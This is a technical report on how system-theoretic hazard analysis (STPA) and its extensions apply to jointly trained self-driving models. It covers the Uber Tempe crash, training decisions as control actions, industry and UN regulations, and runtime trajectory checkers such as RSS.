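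In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe the STPA analysis they carried out before a July 2023 flight test, in which neural-network agents trained by trial and error flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed military aircraft. Control passed between a human, a conventional autopilot and the AI software during a flight, according to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. An analyst can examine such handovers in detail because they take place outside the network.

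The scenarios inside the model are harder to analyze. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's automatic brakes fail to engage after landing because the brake computer wrongly registers the aircraft as already stopped. The analyst then has to find out what could cause this error. The measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working, and the computer may treat this as a standstill. Finding this cause completes the scenario and lets the analyst propose a repair, such as requiring a second sign that the aircraft has stopped.

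An analyst of the driving model can name the general type of failure but not the conditions that produce it. Leveson and Thomas's list of causes includes a controller that receives correct information "but interprets it incorrectly or ignores it". Alpamayo-1.5 fits this description well, since it hit stopped cars although its visual features contained information about them. STPA therefore has a place for such an event, and the critics are wrong if they mean otherwise. But "the model ignores the person" applies to every missed pedestrian, and an engineer cannot use it to predict when the model will miss another.

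An analyst can write the more specific statement, "The process model is wrong because history was discarded", for some designs but not others. In a model like UniAD, an engineer can read the confidence scores and the threshold below which the tracker drops an object's query. The analyst can therefore name the loss of a query and look for situations that cause it, although the loss does not necessarily make the car brake late. VAD does not track objects, so it has nothing comparable to inspect.

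STPA's distinction between the process model and the control algorithm also becomes difficult to apply. Suppose that two models see a person at the kerb who has a 10 per cent chance of stepping out. Model A estimates this chance correctly but brakes only when the odds exceed 20 to 100. Model B brakes when the odds exceed 1 to 100 but estimates the chance at only 0.55 per cent. Neither model brakes. To make them do so, new evidence would have to raise their odds by a factor of

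- Model A: 0.20 ÷ 0.111 = 1.8
- Model B: 0.010 ÷ 0.00556 = 1.8

If both models update their odds in the same way, they start braking in the same frame. Model A has a flawed control algorithm and model B a flawed process model, but an engineer cannot tell them apart by watching the brakes in such scenes. The repairs differ, since A needs a higher training penalty for missed pedestrians and B needs to learn how often people step out. The example assumes that the network contains an estimate and a threshold, but a monolithic model may contain neither in a recognisable form.

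### Experiments in place of explanations

If an analyst cannot work out why a model brakes late, tests may at least show when it does. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA on this principle for models that learn by trial and error. Step 1 is unchanged. Because a network has no separate parts to draw in a control structure, the method divides the task into phases instead. In the paper's example, a delivery drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and the phases are flying to the target area, avoiding obstacles and landing.

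For step 4, Senczyszyn and colleagues use experiments instead of analyzing the control structure. Engineers add noise to the sensors, hide up to half the field of view, delay the sensor data by up to five frames, slow the drone's responses, and vary the wind and fog. They then look for conditions that coincide with unsafe commands. The researchers concede that they "cannot fully interpret neural network policy decisions" and that the method offers no formal guarantees.

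Such tests of the driving model might show that it brakes too late in fog when the images are three frames old. The developer could then keep the car off the road in fog without learning what went wrong inside the model. Knowing when the model fails can be nearly as useful as an explanation for someone who has to decide where a car may drive, but it is less useful for predicting what the model will do in untested conditions.

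Testing every combination of seven adjustable conditions with six settings each would take 6⁷ = 279,936 tests for a single scene, and varying the person, the road or the traffic would add more. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore concentrate the tests on the conditions they consider most important, which again requires judging where the danger is.

An analyst can also design tests around a suspected cause. To check for lost history, engineers could prepare two simulated clips that end with the same image of a person beside the lane. In one she has been walking towards the road, and in the other she has been standing still. If the model plans the same trajectory after both, it is not using her past movement, whatever the reason. Repeating the test with people who push bicycles, carry umbrellas or sit in wheelchairs might show which people this affects. Engineers could have exposed the fault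 in Uber's stack this way without reading its rules, but only if they had thought to test for lost history. The next hidden interaction may involve something else.

### The same analysis of Uber's stack

The hazard and the unsafe control actions in the worked example would have been the same for Uber's test vehicle in Tempe. The loss scenarios would have differed, because an analyst with access to Uber's rules could have written down several causes that can't be identified for a jointly trained model. The last column assumes that such a model replaced Uber's software in the same car, with the same operator.

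| Problem in the Tempe design | Uber's stack | A jointly trained model as a single controller |
|---|---|---|
| Lost movement | The predictor discards past positions when a label changes | The model brakes late for some people who cross the road; cause unknown |
| No expectation of crossing | A pedestrian away from a crosswalk has no goal | Engineers can test such crossings but cannot read what the model expects |
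| Braking delay | The planner holds back braking for one second in an emergency | The model brakes late; engineers cannot find a learned delay in the code |
| Operator not warned | The operator gets no signal when the delay begins | The operator gets no signal when the model is unsure |
| Conflicting brake commands | The brake module cannot choose between Uber's command and Volvo's | The same conflict |

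Knowing about the crash makes it easy to overestimate such an analysis, because someone would still have had to think to ask what happens to a track when a label changes. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons where analysts did not know about an accident that had already happened, only STPA identified its cause. Leveson developed the method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

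Two principles of STPA would still have helped. STPA considers the worst case, so the analyst would not have needed to know how often labels changed. A rule that discards a pedestrian's recorded movement when the label changes is dangerous if the change comes at the wrong moment, and that is reason enough to write the scenario down. Leveson and Thomas also forbid analysts to leave out an unsafe command because a safeguard exists, so Uber could not have dismissed late braking on the grounds that an operator was watching the road.

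An analyst could find the missing warning and the conflict over the brakes in either car, because they involve a person and another company's equipment.

### Human drivers as closed controllers

The objection that no hazard analysis can name the interactions inside a network is stronger against older methods than against STPA. In a fault tree, engineers calculate the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of individual parts, and nobody can give a meaningful failure probability for one learned feature. But Leveson and Thomas reject such figures for software-heavy systems in general. They criticise an aviation requirement that aircraft lose all wheel braking fewer than five times in ten million flights, because nobody can show that software meets it. They prefer requirements about behaviour, such as a maximum time between touchdown and braking.

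STPA also covers human controllers, whose inner workings no engineer can read. Analysts draw a pilot or driver in the same diagram as a computer and call the person's process model a mental model. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that made a soft landing in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not respond, so the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft, did not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work and increased engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forwards into an embankment. Analysts can describe the pilots' mistaken belief without any record of what happened in their brains.

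Engineers can sometimes find the cause of human behaviour by changing or comparing the feedback people receive. At the University of Graz, pilots often broke the pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so the pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer. Engineers can make such comparisons more precisely with a driving model than with a human driver, who remembers the first attempt when repeating a test. They can repeat a scene exactly, erase one pedestrian from it, or restore an earlier version of the model.

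But the explanations of the pilots' behaviour depend on what we know about people. We expect pilots to assume that equipment will work as it did on previous flights, because most people would. Researchers have built such knowledge into STPA. Kou and colleagues mention France's extension, which models how human controllers make decisions, and Liao and colleagues' method for identifying why drivers make errors when they take over from automation. At Uber, an analyst could have predicted that a lone operator on a familiar route would stop paying attention, since psychologists had studied this for decades.

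A network's errors may not resemble human ones. A driver who suddenly could not see would brake or at least panic, but the driving model VAD planned almost the same trajectories when its camera images were blank. An analyst who thought of the model as a kind of driver would probably not have listed that scenario. Research on driving models has begun to identify recurring errors, such as copying the car's own past motion, much as psychology does for human drivers. Analysts could turn these errors into a checklist, but the list is short, comes mostly from research models and may no longer apply once a model is retrained.

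The comparison is even less favourable at scale. One driver's false belief affects one car at a time, and different drivers make different mistakes. But a developer installs the same model in thousands of cars, so a misinterpretation that the analyst missed, such as one triggered by fog, can occur in all of them at once.

The human example also suggests where to look for causes that engineers can address. In one of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, a flight crew fails to switch off a faulty brake computer because the operating procedures do not tell them to. That cause lies outside the crew, and the airline can change it. For a jointly trained model, the equivalent might be a gap in the training recordings. An analyst who considers only the single-controller diagram will not find that gap, because the diagram contains only the finished car and its surroundings.

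STPA can identify the dangerous command and the situation in which it is dangerous, and it has a category for information that a controller receives but ignores. The claim that no hazard analysis can name the internal interactions is therefore too broad. However, Uber's track reset could be repaired directly because its trigger was known, and STPA cannot identify the trigger in a closed model.

### Who has the information?

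So far we have assumed that the analyst has access to everything outside the model. This is rarely true in the car industry, because carmakers buy sensors, brakes and software from suppliers, and each company keeps its designs secret. In *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) interviewed 14 safety experts, with an average of 15 years in the industry, about how this secrecy affects STPA.

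Twelve of the 14 confirmed that carmakers and suppliers do not have full technical insight into each other's work. The same number said that a supplier does not receive the definition of the complete vehicle function, which it needs to decide what belongs in the analysis. Eight reported that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving situations and so cannot identify all the hazards. Eleven said that a supplier sees only the requirements and information for its own part, which is not enough to draw the full control structure.

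STPA's terms are also hard to match to those used in the car industry. A "system" in STPA corresponds to an "item", or vehicle function, in ISO 26262, the industry's main functional safety standard. Published guidelines differ on where STPA's unsafe control actions belong in the industry's process.

Nouri and colleagues propose a reduced version of STPA called Sub-STPA. The carmaker analyses the whole vehicle and passes safety requirements down to its suppliers. A supplier starts from those requirements instead of its own list of hazards, and draws everything outside its part as a single block. In a camera system example, the full diagram had eight elements and the supplier's had two. From this, the researchers estimate that the full analysis takes about four times the effort. When they presented both versions without naming them, 11 of 14 experts recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier.

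The study is limited because all the participants came from the Swedish industry, two of the three researchers worked at Volvo Cars, and the experts judged a hypothetical example rather than a finished analysis. Sub-STPA also depends on the carmaker dividing the requirements correctly. If the carmaker allows errors in the detector and the predictor that together exceed the planner's margin, each supplier can complete its analysis without noticing that the car may hit someone.

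The interviews took place in early 2023, before most of the industry's shift to joint training. Training perception and planning together removes the need to exchange requirements between them, but it also makes the more detailed levels of a design harder to analyze. Nouri and colleagues note that SAE J3187, an industry guideline, recommends switching from STPA to methods such as fault trees at those levels. These methods need parts that can fail in a defined way, and the layers of a jointly trained model do not provide them.

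Analysts' knowledge of the method also limits the analysis. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because new practitioners "may get stuck" there and partly so that reviewers can check a set of scenarios for gaps. Joint training makes this step harder because it leaves analysts with less information, so inexperienced analysts may need the most help there.

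A carmaker that licenses a driving model, as Wayve's customers do, also needs to share information with the model's developer. In the worked example, the model had 0.4 seconds to react because the camera took 0.1 seconds and the brakes took 0.3. The carmaker knows how quickly its brakes respond, and the developer knows how quickly its model changes a trajectory. If the carmaker later fits brakes that take 0.5 seconds and does not tell the developer, the model could still meet its old limit of 0.4 seconds, but the car would stop 3 metres further on and hit the person.

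## Can hazard analysis be extended into the model's layers and its training?

A diagram that shows the driving model as a single controller leaves out the layers inside the model and the people who trained it. Several research groups have tried to add them. The most detailed attempt for end-to-end driving is UniSTPA, a 2025 framework by Kou and colleagues that applies STPA to the whole life cycle of a driving model, from the choice of training scenes to the finished car.

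### Five stages of a model's life

The framework covers five stages:

- Information gathering, in which developers decide which roads, traffic and lighting conditions the training scenes include.
- Data preparation, in which sensors record the scenes and software combines the recordings with a detailed map.
- Closed-loop training, in which the model learns in a simulator that returns the result of each action.
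- Verification, in which an evaluator scores trajectories and a validator rejects those that break the safety criteria.
- Deployment, in which the model drives a production car.

In the training stage, Kou and colleagues also divide the model into perception, navigation, and prediction-and-planning modules and look for unsafe control actions in each.

They applied the framework to a Level 3 motorway driving function, where the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. They listed four losses, including traffic violations and the loss of users' trust, and six hazards, such as failing to keep a safe distance from other road users. They then gave 14 examples of unsafe control actions and traced six of them to causes and safety requirements. The table shows two of those six and one that they did not trace.

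| Unsafe control action | Causes | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-IG1: developers leave out scenes of vehicles weaving across each other at motorway ramps | Weaving poorly understood; regional differences in ramps ignored; dense traffic modelled badly | A library of ramp scenes from several regions; better tools for modelling dense traffic |
| UCA-LT3: the model mispredicts other vehicles' lane changes | Too few complex lane changes in the data; a network too simple to pick up early signs; delays between modules; too little weight on these predictions in the loss | More lane-change data; a network that attends to changes over time; faster sharing of features between modules; a redesigned loss |
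| UCA-LT4: training favours fast cruising over safe merging | None given | None given |

For UCA-LT3, an analyst who treats the model as one controller could write only that the model gives too little weight to the signs of a lane change. Kou and colleagues' framework adds four causes for engineers to check. Three of them (the data, the network design and the loss) are choices that developers made and can look up.

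The requirements are harder to use, because they don't state how early the model must respond. An analyst could work this out. Suppose the car travels at 33 metres per second, and a car 30 metres ahead, travelling 8 metres per second slower, starts to move into its lane. Braking at 3 m/s², the faster car closes another

8² ÷ (2 × 3) = 10.7 metres

before the speeds match. To keep a gap of 10 metres, it has to start braking within (30 − 10 − 10.7) ÷ 8 = 1.2 seconds. Engineers can test this limit, but an analyst could also have derived it without dividing the model into modules.

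One possible cause of UCA-LT4 is the relative size of the rewards and penalties in the training objective. Suppose training gives the model 25 points for holding its speed past a ramp and deducts 1,000 points for a conflict with a merging car. Holding speed then has a positive expected score whenever the chance of a conflict is below 25 ÷ 1,000 = 2.5 per cent. The developers may never have discussed that level of risk, but they accepted it when they chose the two numbers. A safety requirement could oblige them to calculate and justify it.

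### Does UniSTPA open the black box?

Kou and colleagues claim that their analysis of internal modules is "effectively 'decomposing' the AI 'black-box'". They study only modular end-to-end models, and their analysis divides each model into the modules that its designers named. This works only if the dangerous interactions match those divisions.

The diagram alone would not suggest several known interactions. VAD's planner, for example, made little use of the camera images. An analyst could check VAD's perception and find it satisfactory, and the planner would also do well in ordinary scenes. An analyst who sees an arrow from perception to planning will ask whether the information arrives late or incomplete, and the only interaction Kou and colleagues list for UCA-LT3 is a delay. They do not list a planner that receives the right information in time and ignores it, though an analyst who had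 read about VAD could add this entry.

Joint training also makes it harder to separate the modules. Kou and colleagues give perception and planning separate training entries, although planning errors can change the perception weights. In the conflict described earlier, a penalty on the planned path could move the kerb to the wrong place in the model's map. An analyst would have to decide whether that was unsafe training of perception or of planning, and the people responsible for each might assume the others would deal with it.

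With a monolithic model, the three entries for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning would have no module to refer to. An analyst could rewrite them as behaviour, for instance "the model does not brake for debris", but that would treat the whole model as a single controller again. The problem in a fourth entry, conflicting sensor data, would also move inside the network if the model received raw data from each sensor. The other ten UniSTPA entries would still apply without any view inside the model, because they concern the choice of scenes, the overall training objective, verification and the finished car.

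The evidence for UniSTPA is thin. Kou and colleagues describe their case study as validation, but they report no trained model, no test drive and no hazard that engineers later confirmed. In a table comparing UniSTPA with four older methods, they rate it "strong" at analysing learning-based systems and ordinary STPA "moderate". They don't describe an experiment in which independent analysts used both.

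### Other attempts to look deeper

Much of the idea predates UniSTPA. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, most often to road vehicles. Only two modelled the development process as well as the finished system, and none analysed anything smaller than a whole component. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which adds the stages of development and the network's layers to the control structure.

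They demonstrated it on an automatic emergency braking system that learns by trial and error. At the development stage, they found unsafe control actions such as an incomplete reward function, in which a developer forgets a goal the system should pursue. Inside the network, they listed a convolutional layer whose window or step size is too large. Such a layer scans an image through a small moving window and can miss detail if the window moves too far at each step.

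An engineer can check a step size but cannot tell from it which pedestrian the system will miss. A layer's name describes its calculation, not what its numbers represent. For another problem inside the network, a wrong estimate of which action is best, Qi and colleagues recommend more varied training data and other common training techniques, which an experienced developer would probably consider anyway. By their own assessment, DeepSTPA is more comprehensive than STPA but also more costly and difficult.

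Another approach is to adapt fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to end-to-end models. In FMEA, engineers list how each part can fail and what would follow. Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA (2025) took this approach in *HySAFE-AI*, applying both methods to a reference design that combines parts of GAIA-2, a model that generates driving video, and the research model GenAD.

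For each failure, they scored severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplied the scores. One of the two highest results was for imaginary obstacles that appear because engineers have stored the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power:

9 × 7 × 4 = 252

Adding a monitor reduced this to 9 × 7 × 1 = 63. The scores come from expert judgement, and the reduction depends entirely on assuming that the monitor would make the failure easy to detect. If the monitor lowered the detection score only to 3, the result would be 189.

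Pitale and colleagues also list wrong predictions of how other road users will move, as happened in Tempe. They attribute this failure to conditions unlike the training data, such as snowstorms, and assign it to one part of the model. Uber's wrong prediction arose when one part of its system changed a label and another discarded the track, not because of the weather. Pitale and colleagues' fault trees combine failures from several parts, but an analyst would still have to think of this combination.

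Senczyszyn and colleagues did more than compile a list in their analysis of a simulated drone. They also tested how well it avoided obstacles. It succeeded every time in still air, 95 per cent of the time in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, and 55 per cent at 9 metres per second. They concluded that the training had included too little wind, so they added training stages with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report whether the changes worked.

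Their conclusion that the drone was safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second is also doubtful. Even in still air, the drone came closer to a tree than the required 0.25 metres, which their own analysis defines as a hazard. Engineers who measured only successful flights would have missed this.

Newer work does not always address joint training. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) combines the car industry's usual analyses of safety hazards and security threats and applies them to perception networks, but it assumes a standard modular stack.

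### Treating training decisions as commands

The most promising use of these methods is to analyse how people train and release the model, which doesn't require seeing inside the network. People decide which clips to use, how to label them, how heavily to penalise each error, and when to release a new version. An analyst can treat each decision as a control action, the person who makes it as the controller, and the driving model as the controlled process. Test results and fleet data are the feedback.

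| Decision | When it is unsafe | Feedback that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting clips | A filter removes most of the scenes in which a driver braked for a person | A count of such scenes before and after the filter |
| Labelling | Annotators give a person pushing a bicycle different labels in successive frames | Checks of whether a label stays the same over a whole clip |
| Setting penalties | A developer penalises needless braking more heavily without checking for late braking | Braking times in scenes with people at the kerb |
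| Releasing a version | A manager approves a better average score although the car now fails scenes it used to pass | A list of every scene whose result got worse |

An experiment by Luo and colleagues supports the idea that such decisions act like commands to the car. Leaving pedestrian-free scenes out of the training was enough to make a model brake indiscriminately. Release decisions can have similar effects, since Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses after the company deployed a new predictor.

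An example with invented figures shows how this could expose a hidden braking threshold. In one kind of scene, a person at the kerb steps into the road 10 per cent of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9. As in the earlier example, training penalises a missed pedestrian 100 times as heavily as needless braking, and the model brakes when the odds exceed 1 to 100.

The head of data then removes clips with abrupt braking to make the ride smoother. This also removes seven out of eight clips in which a person stepped out, so the model learns odds of 1 to 72. Meanwhile, the head of ride comfort responds to complaints about needless braking by making the penalty for it ten times as heavy, so the odds must now exceed 10 to 100 before the car brakes.

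| Changes made | Odds the model has learned | Odds needed for braking | Does the car brake at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Filter only | 0.014 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Heavier penalty only | 0.111 | 0.100 | Yes |
| Both | 0.014 | 0.100 | No |

If each new frame doubles the odds, the model with both changes needs three more frames, or 0.3 seconds at ten frames per second. At 15 metres per second, the car travels another 4.5 metres in that time. If it would otherwise have stopped 2 metres short of the person, as in the earlier braking example, it now hits her at about 13 mph.

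Each manager could test their own change, find that the car still brakes at once, and approve it. The danger comes from the combination, as in an interface hazard, but here the interface is between two people. An analyst could write it down as follows:

- **Unsafe control action:** The head of ride comfort raises the penalty for needless braking when the training data contain too few people stepping into the road.
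- **Loss scenario:** The head of ride comfort doesn't know about the filter, because the data team reports only the total number of clips. The complaints are misleading too, since nobody steps out in nine out of ten of these scenes and early braking then seems needless to the passengers.
- **Constraint:** Nobody may release a version with either change until the team has tested all current changes together in scenes with people at the kerb. The release manager must reject the version if it brakes too late.

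The analyst can write these entries before training starts, because they depend on who decides what and who tells whom. If the company keeps a training log, engineers can later look up who made each change and when. Uber's engineers could find their braking delay in the code, and engineers working on a trained model could use the log to find the decisions behind a similar delay.

A real model only approximates these odds, so engineers can't calculate how a filter will affect it. They would have to train versions with and without each change and compare how they brake. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, and few companies could afford that many full training runs. Engineers would have to choose the pairs most likely to interact, and could again overlook the dangerous one.

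The release constraint also requires many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that the car brakes too late in fewer than 1 in 1,000 kerb scenes, testers need about 3,000 representative scenes with no late braking, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A general test set may contain only a few such scenes.

Fleet data can help fill this gap, but only if the company collects the right events. Passengers complain about abrupt braking, but a pedestrian whom the car narrowly missed may have no easy way to report it, so the company has to search its recordings for people who came close to the car's path. Kou and colleagues propose a similar design, in which monitors in the car check its motion, perception and trajectory, and developers use the results to calibrate sensors, improve the training and add test scenes.

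A carmaker that licenses its driving model from a developer faces a further obstacle, because the developer owns the training log. The carmaker may know that passengers complain about braking, but not how the developer responds. The contract would have to give the carmaker access to the relevant decisions, or require the developer to do this part of the analysis and share the results.

### What the industry standards ask for

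Industry standards already cover some of this analysis. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as those caused by a sensor's limited performance or an unexpected situation. According to Pitale and colleagues, it recommends checking the training steps for possible errors and using interpretability methods to assess a model's decisions, but gives little guidance on analysing the model's architecture.

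ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Pitale and colleagues write that it mandates safety analysis in every phase of development. Its guidance on existing analysis techniques is only informative, so a developer does not have to use STPA or any particular extension of it. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

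Pitale and colleagues find that these documents lack provisions for the large general-purpose models now used in driving. They had an interest in emphasising this gap because they were proposing a method to fill it. But Kou and colleagues likewise leave aligning UniSTPA with ISO/PAS 8800 to future work, so a company that completed a UniSTPA analysis could not yet assume that it had met the specification.

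### The UN rules on automated driving

Governments are now adding legal requirements. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, describes two votes on identical rules. Countries in a 1958 agreement to recognise each other's vehicle approvals voted for them unanimously. Thirteen members of a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, including the United States and China, also voted in favour.

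The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in autumn 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless the countries block it. The six months therefore cannot end before 28 January 2027. The secretary of the working party behind the rules told AFP that he expected them to take effect that month.

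The rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life, according to UN News (2026). Manufacturers must also present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. They must then monitor and report on their vehicles on the road. The rules depend more on these processes than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

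This approach suits an analysis of training decisions, since auditors could ask who changed a penalty and what feedback that person received. But neither the session reports nor the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) names a method of hazard analysis. Depending on how authorities interpret the rules, a manufacturer might satisfy an auditor by treating the model as one controller. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for the forum's November 2026 session includes a guidance document on safety management, safety cases and monitoring.

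The rules also exclude systems that only assist a driver. Tesla's supervised FSD would therefore appear to fall outside them.

Retraining a jointly trained model to fix one behaviour can change others. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), a summary of guidance from the same UN forum, states that software updates must not significantly modify a certified function without renewed certification. A developer may find it hard to show that a retrained model meets this condition.

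The Netherlands has proposed a different solution, in a document that GlobalAutoRegs dates to 22 October 2026. Authorities would regulate how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors the results. If the forum accepted this, a company with approved processes could retrain its model and install it across its fleet without a new approval, and its release manager might be the last person who could stop a version that brakes too late.

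## Do safety checkers around the model create new interfaces?

After a release manager approves a version of a driving model, a safety checker can still reject individual trajectories on the road. Waymo, NVIDIA, Mobileye and GM all combine learned driving with structure of this kind. But a checker also brings back an interface with a defined message, and that interface can have hazards of its own.

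### How developers combine learning and structure

In Waymo's jointly trained model, one encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. A decoder uses both outputs to forecast what other road users will do, draw a map and generate the car's trajectory. The model also outputs objects and pieces of road in a form software can check. Waymo said in December 2025 that a separate validation layer in the car then verifies each trajectory.

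Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is apparently more than a list of hand-written rules. Waymo also calls it a "hard backstop" but does not explain what the car does when the layer rejects a trajectory.

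NVIDIA uses an end-to-end stack for most of the driving and runs a "classical safety stack" in parallel as a guardrail, starting with a driver-assistance system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry summit, each stack generates a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. A PwC consultant said at the summit that such hybrids of rules and end-to-end learning had become the industry's main approach.

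Mobileye divides driving into sensing, planning and acting, with separate models for each. Its *Compound AI* (2025) argues that core safety principles "don't need to be learned", so the company writes them as formulas. In Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback arrangement, the primary system proposes a trajectory and the guardian only judges whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the car follows the fallback system's trajectory.

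GM's design resembles Waymo's. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes shared encoders, a decoder that produces readable tracks and maps, a part that generates trajectories, and guardrails that act on those trajectories. Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at GM, says that putting guardrails around an ordinary end-to-end model instead would make the car safer but still leave engineers unable to follow how the model decides.

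Wayve keeps the safety judgement inside the learned system, which maps safe paths through traffic as an intermediate output. The map is therefore not a separate checker. According to Claims Journal, Nissan plans to use Wayve's technology in a van by March 2028, but its technology chief still finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

### Is a separate checker necessary?

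Waymo claims to have tried the alternative, a pure end-to-end system. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, its vice-president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. The company has published neither the test nor the threshold, so outsiders can't tell what the system did wrong, how often, or whether more training would have helped. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo.

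Waymo's record of 200 million driverless miles doesn't settle the question, because its software changed over those miles. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida asked Koopman about a possible switch to end-to-end learning. He answered that the result would be "a completely different vehicle" and that claims to carry over Waymo's existing safety data would be suspect.

A better test compares the same driving model with and without a checker. *SafetyNet* (2021) did this in simulation, using a learned planner and a fallback layer that replaced the planner's trajectory when necessary. The layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent but increased overly passive driving by 29.5 per cent. A better planner than this 2021 one would leave the layer fewer collisions to prevent. The experiment supports Waymo's general argument but not its claim about a particular safety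 bar.

Wayve's objection that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in unusual situations also applies to checkers. Suppose a ladder falls off a lorry, and the driving model plans to cross a solid line into an empty lane. A checker that forbids crossing solid lines would reject the plan, and if the fallback only brakes, the car might hit the ladder.

This is a good argument against rules of conduct, which have exceptions. It is weaker against limits such as stopping distance, because a car can't stop any faster in an unusual emergency. Wayve's approach also has a drawback, because if the learned system misjudges where a pedestrian is, it may plan a dangerous path and then rate that path as safe.

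### A following-distance check, step by step

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that express the legal duty of care as distances and speeds. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It cannot guarantee that the car is never in one, since a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it. The formulas do not depend on how the planner works, so engineers can also apply them to trajectories from a neural network.

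Consider a simplified checker in a car that follows another car. Ten times a second it receives the proposed trajectory, the car's own speed, and the position and speed of the car ahead. It receives neither the camera images nor the model's reasons for choosing the trajectory. It then calculates the smallest safe gap:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* during that time and then brakes only at b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

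Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. With ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², which are values chosen for illustration, the required gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

or about two seconds of driving. The checker accepts a trajectory that keeps this gap and rejects one that would shrink it to 35 metres.

Designs differ in how they respond to a rejection. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a car that has come too close brakes until it has restored the gap or stopped. In Primary-Guardian-Fallback, the car switches to the fallback's trajectory, and in NVIDIA's design the arbitration layer can select the other stack's trajectory.

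The simplified checker outputs only yes or no. The output is the same whether the gap was 1 metre too short or 20, so it discards information that whichever component takes over could use. The single label that an object classifier sends to a predictor discards useful information in the same way.

### False rejections and the pressure to relax the rule

Many drivers follow the car ahead by less than two seconds. A model that imitates them might plan a gap of 30 metres, which the checker would reject every time. The car ahead seldom brakes at 8 m/s², so most of these rejections would prevent no collision, and braking without a visible reason endangers the people behind.

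Mobileye acknowledges the general problem. On a residential street lined with parked vehicles, the safest car would drive so slowly that it blocked the traffic. RSS therefore starts from the worst case and then uses adjustable parameters to set the risk that society considers reasonable. This also means that a developer can silence complaints about needless braking by changing a number. If engineers assume that their car can always brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap becomes

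10 + 0.25 + 21² ÷ 12 − 25 = 22 metres

and the checker accepts the 30-metre gap. But suppose the car follows at 22 metres on a wet road, where it manages only 4 m/s² after all. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 12 metres per second, or 27 mph. Uber's one-second braking delay was a response to the same worry about false alarms.

*SafetyNet* measured caution but not false rejections. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured false rejections by a monitor that predicts a few steps ahead and rejects plans that would make the trip impossible to complete. On trajectories without faults, the monitor's false-rejection rate was 1 per cent when it predicted one step ahead and 2 per cent when it predicted two, but in both cases it reacted too late to real problems. Predicting further ahead helped it intervene earlier but can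 make it more cautious, and four steps gave the best compromise in that benchmark.

Rates like these would be far too high for checks that run ten times a second. A car would make 36,000 checks an hour, so a rate of 1 per cent would mean 360 false rejections. Even 1 in 100,000 would interrupt the drive about once every three hours. Waymo's two accounts of its validation layer do not include a rejection rate.

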